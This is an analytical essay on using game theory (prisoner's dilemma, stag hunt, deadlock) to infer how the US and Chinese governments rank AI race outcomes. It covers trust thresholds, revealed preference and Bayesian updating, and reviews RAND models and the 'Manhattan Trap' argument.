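# Inferring how governments rank AI outcomes from what they do and say

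## Which rankings of AI outcomes make a prisoner's dilemma, and which a stag hunt?

The United States and China lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each government wants its own country to come out ahead. Writers often describe this rivalry with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Many use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would most like to lead alone, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back together. In another model, the stag hunt, each government would most like both to hold back, but may still race because it does not trust the other to do so.

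The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in how a government ranks two of the four outcomes. Nobody can observe that ranking directly, so an outsider has to infer it from what the government does and what its officials say. Because the difference between the models is so narrow, the outsider needs exact definitions to start from.

### Two choices and four outcomes

Suppose two governments each make a single choice, either to race to build the most advanced AI or to hold back. Each government then has four possible outcomes to rank.

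- Mutual restraint (R): both governments hold back on the most advanced AI.
- Unilateral lead (T): one's own side races while the rival holds back.
- Mutual race (P): both sides race.
- Falling behind alone (S): one's own side holds back while the rival races.

The letters are the standard ones for the prisoner's dilemma and stand for reward, temptation, punishment and "sucker" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). A government's payoff ranking is the order in which it prefers the four outcomes.

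"Holding back" could mean quite different things in AI policy, and a government's ranking may depend on which is meant. In the mildest version, the US and China would exchange practices for testing models before release and alert each other to serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this plan in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither step would oblige either country to build less. Later that month Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Such an agreement would limit how armed forces use AI, but not how AI is developed. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member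 of Congress also quoted by VOA, went much further and demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

Only something like Ansari's version counts as mutual restraint as defined here. A government could sincerely rank a shared rule on military command first and still want to be the only one at the frontier of model development.

### Three rankings in numbers

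In each table below, the first number in a cell is the government's payoff and the second is the rival's. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

The prisoner's dilemma has the ranking T > R > P > S:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the government gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the government gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the rival does. A government in this position does not have to predict its rival's choice, or even know what the rival wants. When both governments reason this way, each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

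Mutual race is also the only Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both governments are racing, one that stops by itself drops from 2 to 0, so it keeps racing. If both are holding back, one that races by itself climbs from 3 to 4, so each side would have a reason to break a bare promise to hold back.

The stag hunt has the ranking R > T > P > S. The numbers are the same except that R and T have changed places:

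| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now neither government has a dominant strategy, because the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, holding back gives 4 and racing gives 3. If the rival races, holding back gives 0 and racing gives 2. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both governments prefer mutual restraint, but if both are racing, a government that stops on its own does worse.

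The stag hunt is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who surround a deer, but would each run off after a hare that came within reach. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) starts from a version in which a hunter gets 3 for a hare whatever the others do, 4 for a share of the deer, and 0 for waiting for the deer alone. T and P are therefore equal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows either order as long as R is first and S last. For an arms race it makes sense to put T above P, since a government that races presumably prefers that its rivals don't.

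Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, holds that in theory only the order of the payoffs matters when a game is played once. This is right for the prisoner's dilemma but less convincing for a stag hunt in which a government is unsure whether its rival will hold back. In that case, the sizes of the gaps between payoffs determine the trust threshold, which is the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which holding back is worth the risk.

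Deadlock has the ranking T > P > R > S:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, racing is again dominant and mutual racing is the only equilibrium, but both governments prefer it to mutual restraint, so neither would gain from an agreement to hold back. Oye gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. He also cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that an observer who sees conflict should consider deadlock before puzzling over why two states failed to reach a common goal. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars had used them to explain. The same caution applies to AI, because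 a government that expects large benefits from the technology and thinks the dangers are small could regard a joint pause as a loss.

Other rankings produce chicken or harmony. In chicken (T > R > S > P), a mutual race is the worst outcome, so a government whose rival races would rather fall behind than race too. In harmony, a government does best to hold back whatever its rival does, so both hold back without any agreement.

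### R against T

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock all rank T > P > S and differ only in where they place mutual restraint (R). It comes first in a stag hunt, second in a prisoner's dilemma and third in deadlock. To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, then, one only has to know whether a government prefers mutual restraint to a unilateral lead (T). Evidence that it fears falling behind alone (S) doesn't help, because that outcome ranks last in both games.

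The economist Amartya Sen drew this distinction for groups of people rather than pairs of states, in a paper on how much a society should save and invest, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen 1967). Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates Sen's two games in modern terms. The "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although everyone would prefer that all cooperate. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is a person's best choice if and only if all the others cooperate. The stag hunt's other common name, the assurance game, reflects the same idea. Hammond finds that the two games differ in whether the last person gains by cooperating or by defecting when everybody else cooperates, which is again the comparison between R and T.

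Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the stag hunt to armed states. In his ranking, general disarmament comes first, followed by being armed while others are disarmed, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and last being disarmed while others are armed. He was writing about the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He argued that states can fail to disarm even when they all want disarmament most. One of them may suspect that another misunderstands the situation, cannot control its impulses, or distrusts a third party, and voicing that suspicion makes everyone more likely to defect. The prisoner's dilemma differs, he wrote, because it has "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect". In the tables for both games, a government whose rival races gains 2 by racing too, which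 is the defensive incentive. If the rival holds back, racing gains the government 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the offensive incentive, but loses it 1 in the stag hunt.

Jervis also found a real ranking in a 1903 British army memorandum. It compared the results of building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one as well. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better or worse off than before. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. In the letters used here, that is T > P > S. The memorandum left out the case in which neither side built, and Jervis remarks that the omission strongly biased the analysis. Without that case, a reader cannot tell whether the memorandum's author was in a stag hunt, a prisoner's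 dilemma or a deadlock with Russia, because the three games differ only in where that case ranks.

The tables give both governments the same ranking, but real governments need not match. Suppose the first has the stag hunt ranking and the second has the prisoner's dilemma ranking. The second races whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it races too, because racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it 0. Both like this outcome less than mutual restraint, and the first would gladly have kept an agreement. An analyst therefore needs to identify each government's ranking separately.

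### What would end the race in each game

Jervis lists three kinds of change that make cooperation more likely: higher payoffs for cooperating, lower payoffs for defecting, and a stronger expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. In a stag hunt, the third can be enough. Once a government is confident that its rival is holding back, it will hold back too without being threatened, because cooperating gets it 4 and defecting gets it 3. The practical task is to provide that confidence, through inspections or some other way of checking what the rival is doing.

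In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a government races even when inspectors have assured it that its rival is holding back, because racing alone (T) is worth 4 and mutual restraint (R) is worth only 3. To change that choice, T has to fall below R. Suppose that an agreement attaches a penalty worth 1.5 to racing while the other side complies. T falls from 4 to 2.5, the ranking becomes R > T > P > S, and the governments are now in a stag hunt. Each still needs assurance that the other will hold back, so a prisoner's dilemma requires a change in payoffs in addition to the assurance needed in a stag hunt.

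Repeated dealings can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, with no outside enforcer. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 0.6 chance, after each round, of playing another. One kind of player always defects. The other, called Trigger, cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. The game lasts two and a half rounds on average, so two Trigger players earn an average of 5 each. A constant defector who meets a Trigger player earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4.5. Two constant defectors average 2.5 each, and a Trigger player who meets a defector averages 1.5. These totals are in the order of a stag hunt. With the same 0.6 chance of another round, the prisoner's dilemma table above gives totals of 7.5, 7, 5 and 3, and it becomes a stag hunt once that chance passes one half. Skyrms cautions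 that repetition replaces one problem of cooperation with another, since a player who expects the others to defect will still defect.

It is doubtful whether AI competition repeats in the way this argument requires. Oye sets three conditions: the states expect to go on dealing with each other, they give real weight to the future, and one round does not change the payoffs of the next. Military budgets roughly meet these conditions, but a surprise attack fails the third because it changes the payoffs of later rounds. If a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will hold a lasting advantage, its position is closer to that of a surprise attacker, since its rival may get no later round in which to retaliate. Only a penalty that arrives before it gains that advantage would deter such a government.

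The order of moves also matters. In a stag hunt, one government can visibly hold back first, and a rival with the same ranking will follow, because it gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the stag hunt as an easy case when the players move in turn. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the second government races and leaves the first with S. A government that pauses alone therefore risks getting S if it has misjudged its rival's ranking, and its willingness to take that risk depends on how bad S would be. American officials and scientists disagreed about how bad it would be when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recalls that opponents of the programme thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

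Assurance and penalties both fail if the two sides cannot agree on what counts as a breach. Oye notes that Washington and Moscow disagreed sharply about what violated the terms of détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s. Two governments that promise to "hold back" on AI could have the same problem. If one means halting the training of larger models and the other means keeping AI out of military command, each can keep its own promise and still appear to the other to be cheating.

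## Why can the same race come from either game?

When two governments race, an outsider sees only that outcome, and all three games can produce it. In the prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock, a government races whatever it believes about its rival. In a stag hunt, it races only if it has enough doubt that its rival will hold back. The amount of doubt needed depends on the payoffs and can be small.

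### How sure a stag hunt government has to be

Let p be the probability, in the government's own judgement, that its rival will hold back. If the government holds back too, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p, so holding back is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average. Racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good as racing when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what the government expects to gain by joining a rival that holds back instead of exploiting it. The right side is what it expects to lose by holding back against a rival that races. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

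p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back therefore races, even though it prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome.

Now suppose that falling behind alone is worth −10 instead of 0, perhaps because the government thinks that the first country to build superintelligence could dictate terms to everyone else. The ranking is still a stag hunt's, but the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 0.92. A government that is 90% sure that its rival will hold back therefore races, because it gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average by racing and only 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10) = 2.6 by holding back.

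The other payoffs affect the threshold too. The payoff changes that Jervis found to favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also lower the threshold in a stag hunt. For example, if a government comes to see the race as more dangerous, so that P falls from 2 to 1, its threshold drops from two thirds to one half. Fear of the technology therefore favours cooperation, while fear of the rival favours racing.

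The threshold also rises as the government's preference for mutual restraint over a unilateral lead weakens. If R is 3.1 and T is 3, the government has to be 95% sure that its rival will show restraint. Once R falls below T, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no probability is high enough. A government that only slightly prefers mutual restraint will therefore race at almost every level of trust, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

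### What a choice reveals

Economists have long tried to infer what people want from what they do, and they call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. Paul Samuelson started the approach in 1938, hoping to base economics on choices alone and drop utility, which nobody could observe.

The method works best when the chooser knows what each option will lead to. Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that models of consumer choice usually leave out beliefs because they assume consumers have all the relevant information. A government deciding whether to race doesn't know what its rival will do, which is the most important information for its choice.

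Beck illustrates this problem with an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what she eats next. An observer could make the same mistake about a stag hunt government that races out of distrust. If he concludes that it wants a unilateral lead, he will wrongly predict that it would keep racing after inspectors showed that its rival had stopped.

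Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, wanted economists to abandon revealed preference. He thought its defenders had confused the reasonable demand that economic theories be testable with the mistaken demand that economists never refer to subjective states. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015), he pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma contains preferences that behaviour cannot define, because each player prefers the outcomes in which the other cooperates but cannot choose what the other does.

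By the same reasoning, a government's choice can reveal little about how it ranks AI outcomes. If it knows that its rival is racing, it can only choose between P and S, so racing shows only that it prefers P to S, as it would in all three games. If it knew that its rival was holding back, racing would show that it prefers T to R, which would rule out the stag hunt, but observers don't see it face that choice during a mutual race. The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock differ in how they rank R and P, and neither government can choose between those outcomes alone because moving from one to the other requires both to change course.

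Some philosophers still defend revealed preference, the view that a preference is just a pattern in choices. On this view, to prefer X to Y is to choose X in certain circumstances where Y is also available. Beck names Thoma, Clarke and Vredenburgh among its defenders but rejects their arguments. If the view is right, "this government prefers mutual restraint to a unilateral lead" means that the government would hold back if it were sure its rival was holding back. An outsider would still have to see the government in that position, or find out in some other way what it would do there.

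Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, found the practical obstacles just as serious. Samuelson's method needs many choices by one person facing different prices. Researchers rarely have such data, so Manski calls the method more a thought experiment than a practical proposal. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden developed a more usable version, which needs only one choice from each person in a large random sample. Neither version fits AI competition very well, because there are only two governments to observe and neither has yet faced a rival that had clearly stopped racing.

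Manski's best example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski imagines two kinds of proposer, one who cares only about his own payoff and one who cares equally about both players' payoffs. He gives each of them one of three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept a given offer, which makes six types. With $100 to divide, they make these offers:

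| What the proposer believes about acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% likely at $0, rising to certain at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Impossible at $0, rising to certain at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Impossible at $0, rising to certain only at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer $50, and two of those four are selfish. If all six types are equally common, a $50 offer doesn't change the odds that the proposer is selfish rather than fair. A selfish proposer may offer $50 because he fears a refusal, just as a government that wants mutual restraint may race because it fears being left behind. This is observational equivalence, where different explanations predict the same behaviour.

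Economists usually get around the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski thinks this is often very implausible, because people forming expectations face the same inference problems as the economists who study them. He shows that a wrong assumption about beliefs can produce a badly wrong conclusion about preferences. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they do not care about the returns. An analyst of AI policy could make the same mistake. If both governments want mutual restraint but neither believes that the other does, an analyst who assumes that each has read the other correctly would have to conclude that they are racing because they want to lead.

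### How far one race should move an observer

Even when two explanations are both consistent with a race, one may make it more probable. An observer who sees a race can use Bayes' rule to update the odds between the explanations. The rule multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the race is under one explanation than under the other.

Suppose the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are equally likely at the outset. A government in the prisoner's dilemma always races. In the stag hunt, if falling behind alone is worth −2, the government races whenever its trust is below a threshold of 4/5. If every level of trust from zero to complete confidence is equally plausible, it races in 80% of cases. Seeing a government race therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises the probability of the prisoner's dilemma from 50% to about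 56%.

The worse it is to fall behind, the less an observer learns:

| Payoff for falling behind alone (S) | Share of cases in which a stag hunt government races | Probability of a prisoner's dilemma after seeing it race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 60% |
| −2 | 80% | 56% |
| −10 | 92% | 52% |

If a government with the stag hunt ranking would certainly race, the ratio is one and the odds stay even. This assumption is probably more accurate for two strategic rivals than the one in the first row, because low trust is more plausible between them than high trust. But if the two governments were close allies, and one with the stag hunt ranking would race in only 10% of cases, seeing it race would raise the probability of the prisoner's dilemma ranking to 91%.

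With such a weak ratio, an observer's conclusion depends almost entirely on their starting opinion. If the ratio is 1.25, two observers who reason correctly from the same race can still disagree widely: one who began 80% confident in the prisoner's dilemma would end at 83%, and one who began at 20% would end at 24%.

Including deadlock as a possibility weakens the evidence further. A deadlock government, like a prisoner's dilemma government, is certain to race. If an observer starts by giving each of the three games a probability of one third, then seeing a race raises the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock to about 36% each and lowers the stag hunt to 29%. The odds between the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock stay the same however long the observer watches. The difference between them matters for policy because two prisoner's dilemma governments would both gain from an enforceable agreement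 to stop, while two deadlock governments would both lose from it.

A race does exclude some rankings. A government playing harmony would hold back whatever its rival did, so racing rules out harmony. If the government knows that its rival is racing, its own racing also rules out chicken, because a chicken player would rather fall behind than race. An observer can therefore conclude that a government in a known mutual race prefers P to S, but that preference holds in all three remaining games.

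### When both governments would rather hold back

The security dilemma literature describes how two governments with stag hunt preferences could still race. Yoder and Haynes define the dilemma as a situation in which states with benign intentions towards each other come into conflict because of misplaced distrust. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when this can happen.

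In Kydd's model, states do not know each other's type. A security seeker would rather return cooperation than exploit it, which is the stag hunt preference for R over T. An expansionist would rather exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Kydd defines trust as a state's belief that the other is a security seeker. Cooperation is possible only if each state's trust reaches a minimum level, which depends on its payoffs. Two security seekers can therefore both race because neither knows the other's type, even if both are rational and read the evidence correctly.

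Suppose that 60% of governments are security seekers with the first stag hunt table's payoffs, that the rest have the prisoner's dilemma ranking, and that each government knows only these proportions about its rival. Even if every security seeker were willing to hold back, the chance that a rival would hold back would be 60%, which is below the threshold of two thirds, so security seekers race too. If governments meet at random, 36% of pairs consist of two security seekers, 48% of one of each type, and 16% of two prisoner's dilemma governments. Every pair races, and an outsider who sees only the race cannot tell which kind of pair it is.

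The mixed pair is the most common in this example, but discussions of which game "the US and China" are playing tend to overlook it. In a mixed pair, the security seeker's distrust is justified. Better information cannot end the race, because the more the security seeker learns about its rival, the surer it is that it should race. Its racing is also not evidence of how it ranks the outcomes, since it would race against this rival in any of the three games.

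Kydd calls a spiral of hostility tragic when both sides are security seekers. He finds that rational states can end up in tragic spirals, but that spirals involving at least one expansionist state are far more likely. States that learn rationally are right about each other more often than not. This is a serious objection to assuming that every arms race is a misunderstanding. How far it applies to AI depends on how much each government knows about the other's laboratories and intentions, since poor information makes more of the suspicion mistaken.

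A government also has to consider what its rival believes. Suppose it is 80% sure that the rival is a security seeker, but sees only an 80% chance that a security seeker would trust it enough to hold back. The chance of restraint is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so a government that needs a chance of at least two thirds to hold back will race. In an arms race model by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, a small chance of meeting a determined racer can set off this kind of fear, which spreads until everyone arms.

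*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes these sources of conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misunderstanding concerns beliefs about beliefs, as in the 64% example. Misperception means seeing the adversary's actions imperfectly. In AI, a rival's companies could build a data centre for ordinary commercial use, and a government could mistake it for part of a national race for superintelligence.

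Suspicion can also grow once a race has begun. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) showed that a military build-up can rationally make other states more afraid, without the psychological bias that many scholars had blamed. Suppose a government is 70% sure its rival is a security seeker, and thinks a security seeker would hold back in 96% of cases and an expansionist never would. It puts the chance of restraint at 0.7 × 0.96, or 67.2%, which is just above its threshold of two thirds, so it holds back. Then it sees the rival race. By Bayes' rule, its confidence that the rival is a security seeker falls to (0.7 × 0.04)/(0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3), or about 9%, so it races too, even though the rival may have been a security seeker.

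The Cold War shows how hard it is to settle such cases from the historical record. Revisionist historians see its origins as a tragic spiral between two states that mainly wanted security. Kydd sides with the traditional account, in which the United States wanted security and was trusting at first, while the Soviet Union was suspicious and possibly expansionist. His models do not require that conclusion, since in them stronger states are more likely to be expansionist, and the United States was militarily far ahead in 1945. Models of this kind can produce almost any pattern of behaviour, given suitable beliefs and preferences, so a fit with the Cold War is only weak evidence for any one of them. Kydd used the models to guide his search for evidence and did not offer his case studies as tests.

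### Restraint can mislead as well

Restraint would be much better evidence of how governments rank outcomes if they played only once. A government with prisoner's dilemma preferences never holds back in a single round, so one clear act of restraint would rule out those preferences. But if governments expect to deal with each other again, even one with those preferences may hold back.

In the prisoner's dilemma table (R = 3, T = 4, P = 2, S = 0), a government may face a rival that plays Trigger, which means the rival never cooperates again after a defection. If the government breaks the truce, it gains 1 at once, because it gets T instead of R, but loses 1 in every later round, because it gets P instead of R. If each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, the government can expect 1.5 later rounds, so it would gain 1 and then lose 1.5. It therefore keeps the truce, although it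 would still prefer a unilateral lead in any single round.

This government may be impossible to tell from a stag hunt government. With the same 0.6 chance, the repeated game's totals were 7.5, 7, 5 and 3, in the places of R, T, P and S. The trust threshold is therefore (5 − 3)/((7.5 − 7) + (5 − 3)), or 80%. A stag hunt government that plays a single round with S at −2 has the same threshold. Both would race when their trust was below 80% and hold back when it was above, even though the first prefers T to R in each round and the second prefers R to T.

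People may also hold back for reasons unrelated to how they rank the outcomes. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, considered two prisoners who each follow a rule of not letting the other down. Both stay silent, as if they had assurance game preferences, so an observer who infers preferences from choices will get theirs wrong. Both also end up with an outcome they prefer to the one they would have reached by acting on their actual preferences. A government could likewise keep to a treaty out of respect for law, or because a legislature insists on it, while its leaders would still rather be ahead alone.

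Suppose a prisoner's dilemma government in a repeated game holds back in 15% of plausible cases and a stag hunt government in 20%. If we start out thinking the two games are equally likely, seeing a government hold back raises the probability of a stag hunt to only 57%, whereas in a single round it would have proved the game was a stag hunt. Racing is weaker evidence too, because the prisoner's dilemma government now races in only 85% of cases. Seeing a government race raises the probability of a prisoner's dilemma to just under 52%.

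All this matters less if AI competition is not really repeated. If one side could win a lasting advantage in a single round, restraint would be better evidence of a stag hunt ranking.

### Does a long and expensive race show a taste for racing?

Years of expensive racing are better evidence of what a government wants than a single decision is, though weaker than they seem. A government that truly preferred mutual restraint might have looked for a way out in that time.

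Once both sides are racing and each expects the other to continue, further years of racing don't help an observer tell the two games apart. A stag hunt government then races for certain, as a prisoner's dilemma government does, because it would get −2 by stopping and gets 2 by carrying on. Each further year therefore has a likelihood ratio of one. In the case where S is −2, the first year has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which raises the probability of the prisoner's dilemma from 50% to 56%, and it is still 56% after ten years. If each year were independent evidence with a ratio of 1.25, the probability would reach 90%.

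In models of repeated conflict, a race that began in error can also last a long time. In the published version of their chapter, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) examine what happens when states sometimes misperceive each other's actions. Cooperation eventually follows if the misperceptions are public, meaning both sides know what each has seen, but private misperceptions lead to conflict traps. Limited memory produces cycles of conflict, so a long spell of hostility need not be permanent.

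The reply is stronger when it concerns what a government has not tried. Over ten years, a stag hunt government might well test its rival with some small act of restraint. Suppose it had a 5% chance of doing so each year, while a prisoner's dilemma government never would. Ten years without an attempt would then raise the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 56% to about 68%. This increase comes entirely from the missing attempts, not from the racing. But if even a small pause could mean falling behind for good, a stag hunt government might never dare to make one. Costly reassurance, in which a state takes a risk to show that it can be trusted, is least attractive when S is very low.

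The most that a government would pay to race instead of holding back is p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S), where p is the probability it assigns to its rival holding back and the payoffs leave out the cost of racing. If it is sure that its rival is racing, p is zero and the limit is P − S. That is 2 in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma tables, and 12 in both if S is −10. Heavy spending in a mutual race is therefore evidence that a government dreads falling behind, which it would in either game.

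Spending reveals more when the government thinks its rival may well hold back. At p = 0.5 and S = 0, a stag hunt government would pay at most 0.5 to race and a prisoner's dilemma government up to 1.5, so an observer who saw a government pay 1 could rule out the stag hunt. With S at −10, the limits are 5.5 and 6.5, and most levels of spending fit both games. An observer can't infer anything from the size of a budget without knowing how much the government trusts its rival and how bad it thinks falling behind would be.

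Uncertainty about a rival's endurance can also cause a long and costly race, even without mistrust of motives or a preference for leading over mutual restraint. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models the view of Cold War hawks, in which two states have a real conflict of interest and at least one may be unable to bear the strain of higher military spending. The states race because neither is sure how much the other can bear. A government could race on AI for the same reason, hoping that its rival would run short of chips, electricity or money first. Its persistence would then show how long it thought it could hold out, not whether it would have accepted mutual restraint at the start.

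## What do models of the AI race assume about payoffs?

Researchers can infer little about how a government ranks AI outcomes from the fact that it is racing, so some start from the technology instead. They assume how good winning would be, how bad losing would be and how likely a catastrophe is, then calculate how a rational government would rank the outcomes. Some conclude that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and others that it is a stag hunt, mostly because they assume different payoffs.

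### When the prize outweighs the risk

One of the simplest of these models comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, a US policy research organisation. In the model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B.

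If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. Once either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. The four outcomes are then worth:

- R = ½(A + B)
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = ½(A + B) − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

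Subtracting R from T leaves (½ − x)(A − B) − c. The first term, g, is what a country expects to gain by overtaking a rival that keeps to the baseline pace. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than c, because T then exceeds R, and a stag hunt if g is smaller.

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, then g is 2. With a cost of 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, which is a stag hunt. The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues say that the outcome depends on whether the United States and China both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

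The trust threshold in this model is g/c. With a gain (g) of 2 and a loss (c) of 3, a country needs to be two thirds sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the loss rises to 20, it needs to be only 10% sure.

Deadlock is impossible in the basic model because the payoff from mutual restraint (R) always exceeds the payoff from a mutual race (P) by c. When both countries accelerate, their chances of winning stay even, so racing only adds danger. A government that wanted AGI sooner, perhaps for medicine or economic growth, might prefer a mutual race, but the model gives no value to speed itself.

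The model also assumes that one racing country brings the whole cost, so P is always larger than S. A government whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, and it is an important one. If one racer costs everybody 3 and two racers cost everybody 6, P in the example above falls from 3 to 0 while S stays at 1, so a country does best to hold back even if its rival races. If the cost instead rises from 1 to 4, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken.

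In a second version of the model, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose that each country sticks to one pace and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given round. In the example of the prisoner's dilemma (g = 2, c = 1), restraint can then be stable if a country earns at least 0.11 more per round at the shared baseline pace than by accelerating alone. In the stag hunt (g = 2, c = 3), restraint stops being an equilibrium if accelerating alone earns over 0.11 more per round. The second case is probably more realistic, since companies make money by selling better models sooner. If AGI seems far off, small differences in ordinary revenue can therefore determine which game the countries are in.

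A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts with a more hostile choice, a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. In both RAND papers, restraint becomes attractive only when the shared danger is large enough.

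### The argument that a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to people who want a US crash programme to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They think this proposal requires two assumptions: that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that a state that accepted both should be afraid to race.

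One reason is the risk of war. If ASI could disable a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, hoping the war would stay limited. It might do nothing if it did not understand what ASI could do, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. It might never find out about the project, although a programme of that size would be very hard to hide. Or it might hold off because it expected to win the race, but then the race is close and the first state cannot count on victory.

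Loss of control is another reason, because a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. ASI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control is highest when abilities grow that fast, and that competition leaves less time to develop safeguards.

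Finally, the people who controlled ASI would gain power at home as well as abroad. Katzke and Futerman expect a successful US project to undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

To reach that conclusion, they have to show that these dangers make a unilateral lead (T) worse than mutual restraint. Showing that a mutual race is dangerous isn't enough, since a government in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. The risk of attack does lower T, because a rival with no ASI project of its own has even more reason to strike. Loss of control lowers T less clearly, because although very fast growth might be dangerous for a lone developer too, a state whose rival has stopped can spend longer on safety.

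Concentrated power is a drawback only to a government that wants limits on its own power. A US administration or China's ruling party might see it as a benefit, unless it feared losing power to the people who ran the AI system.

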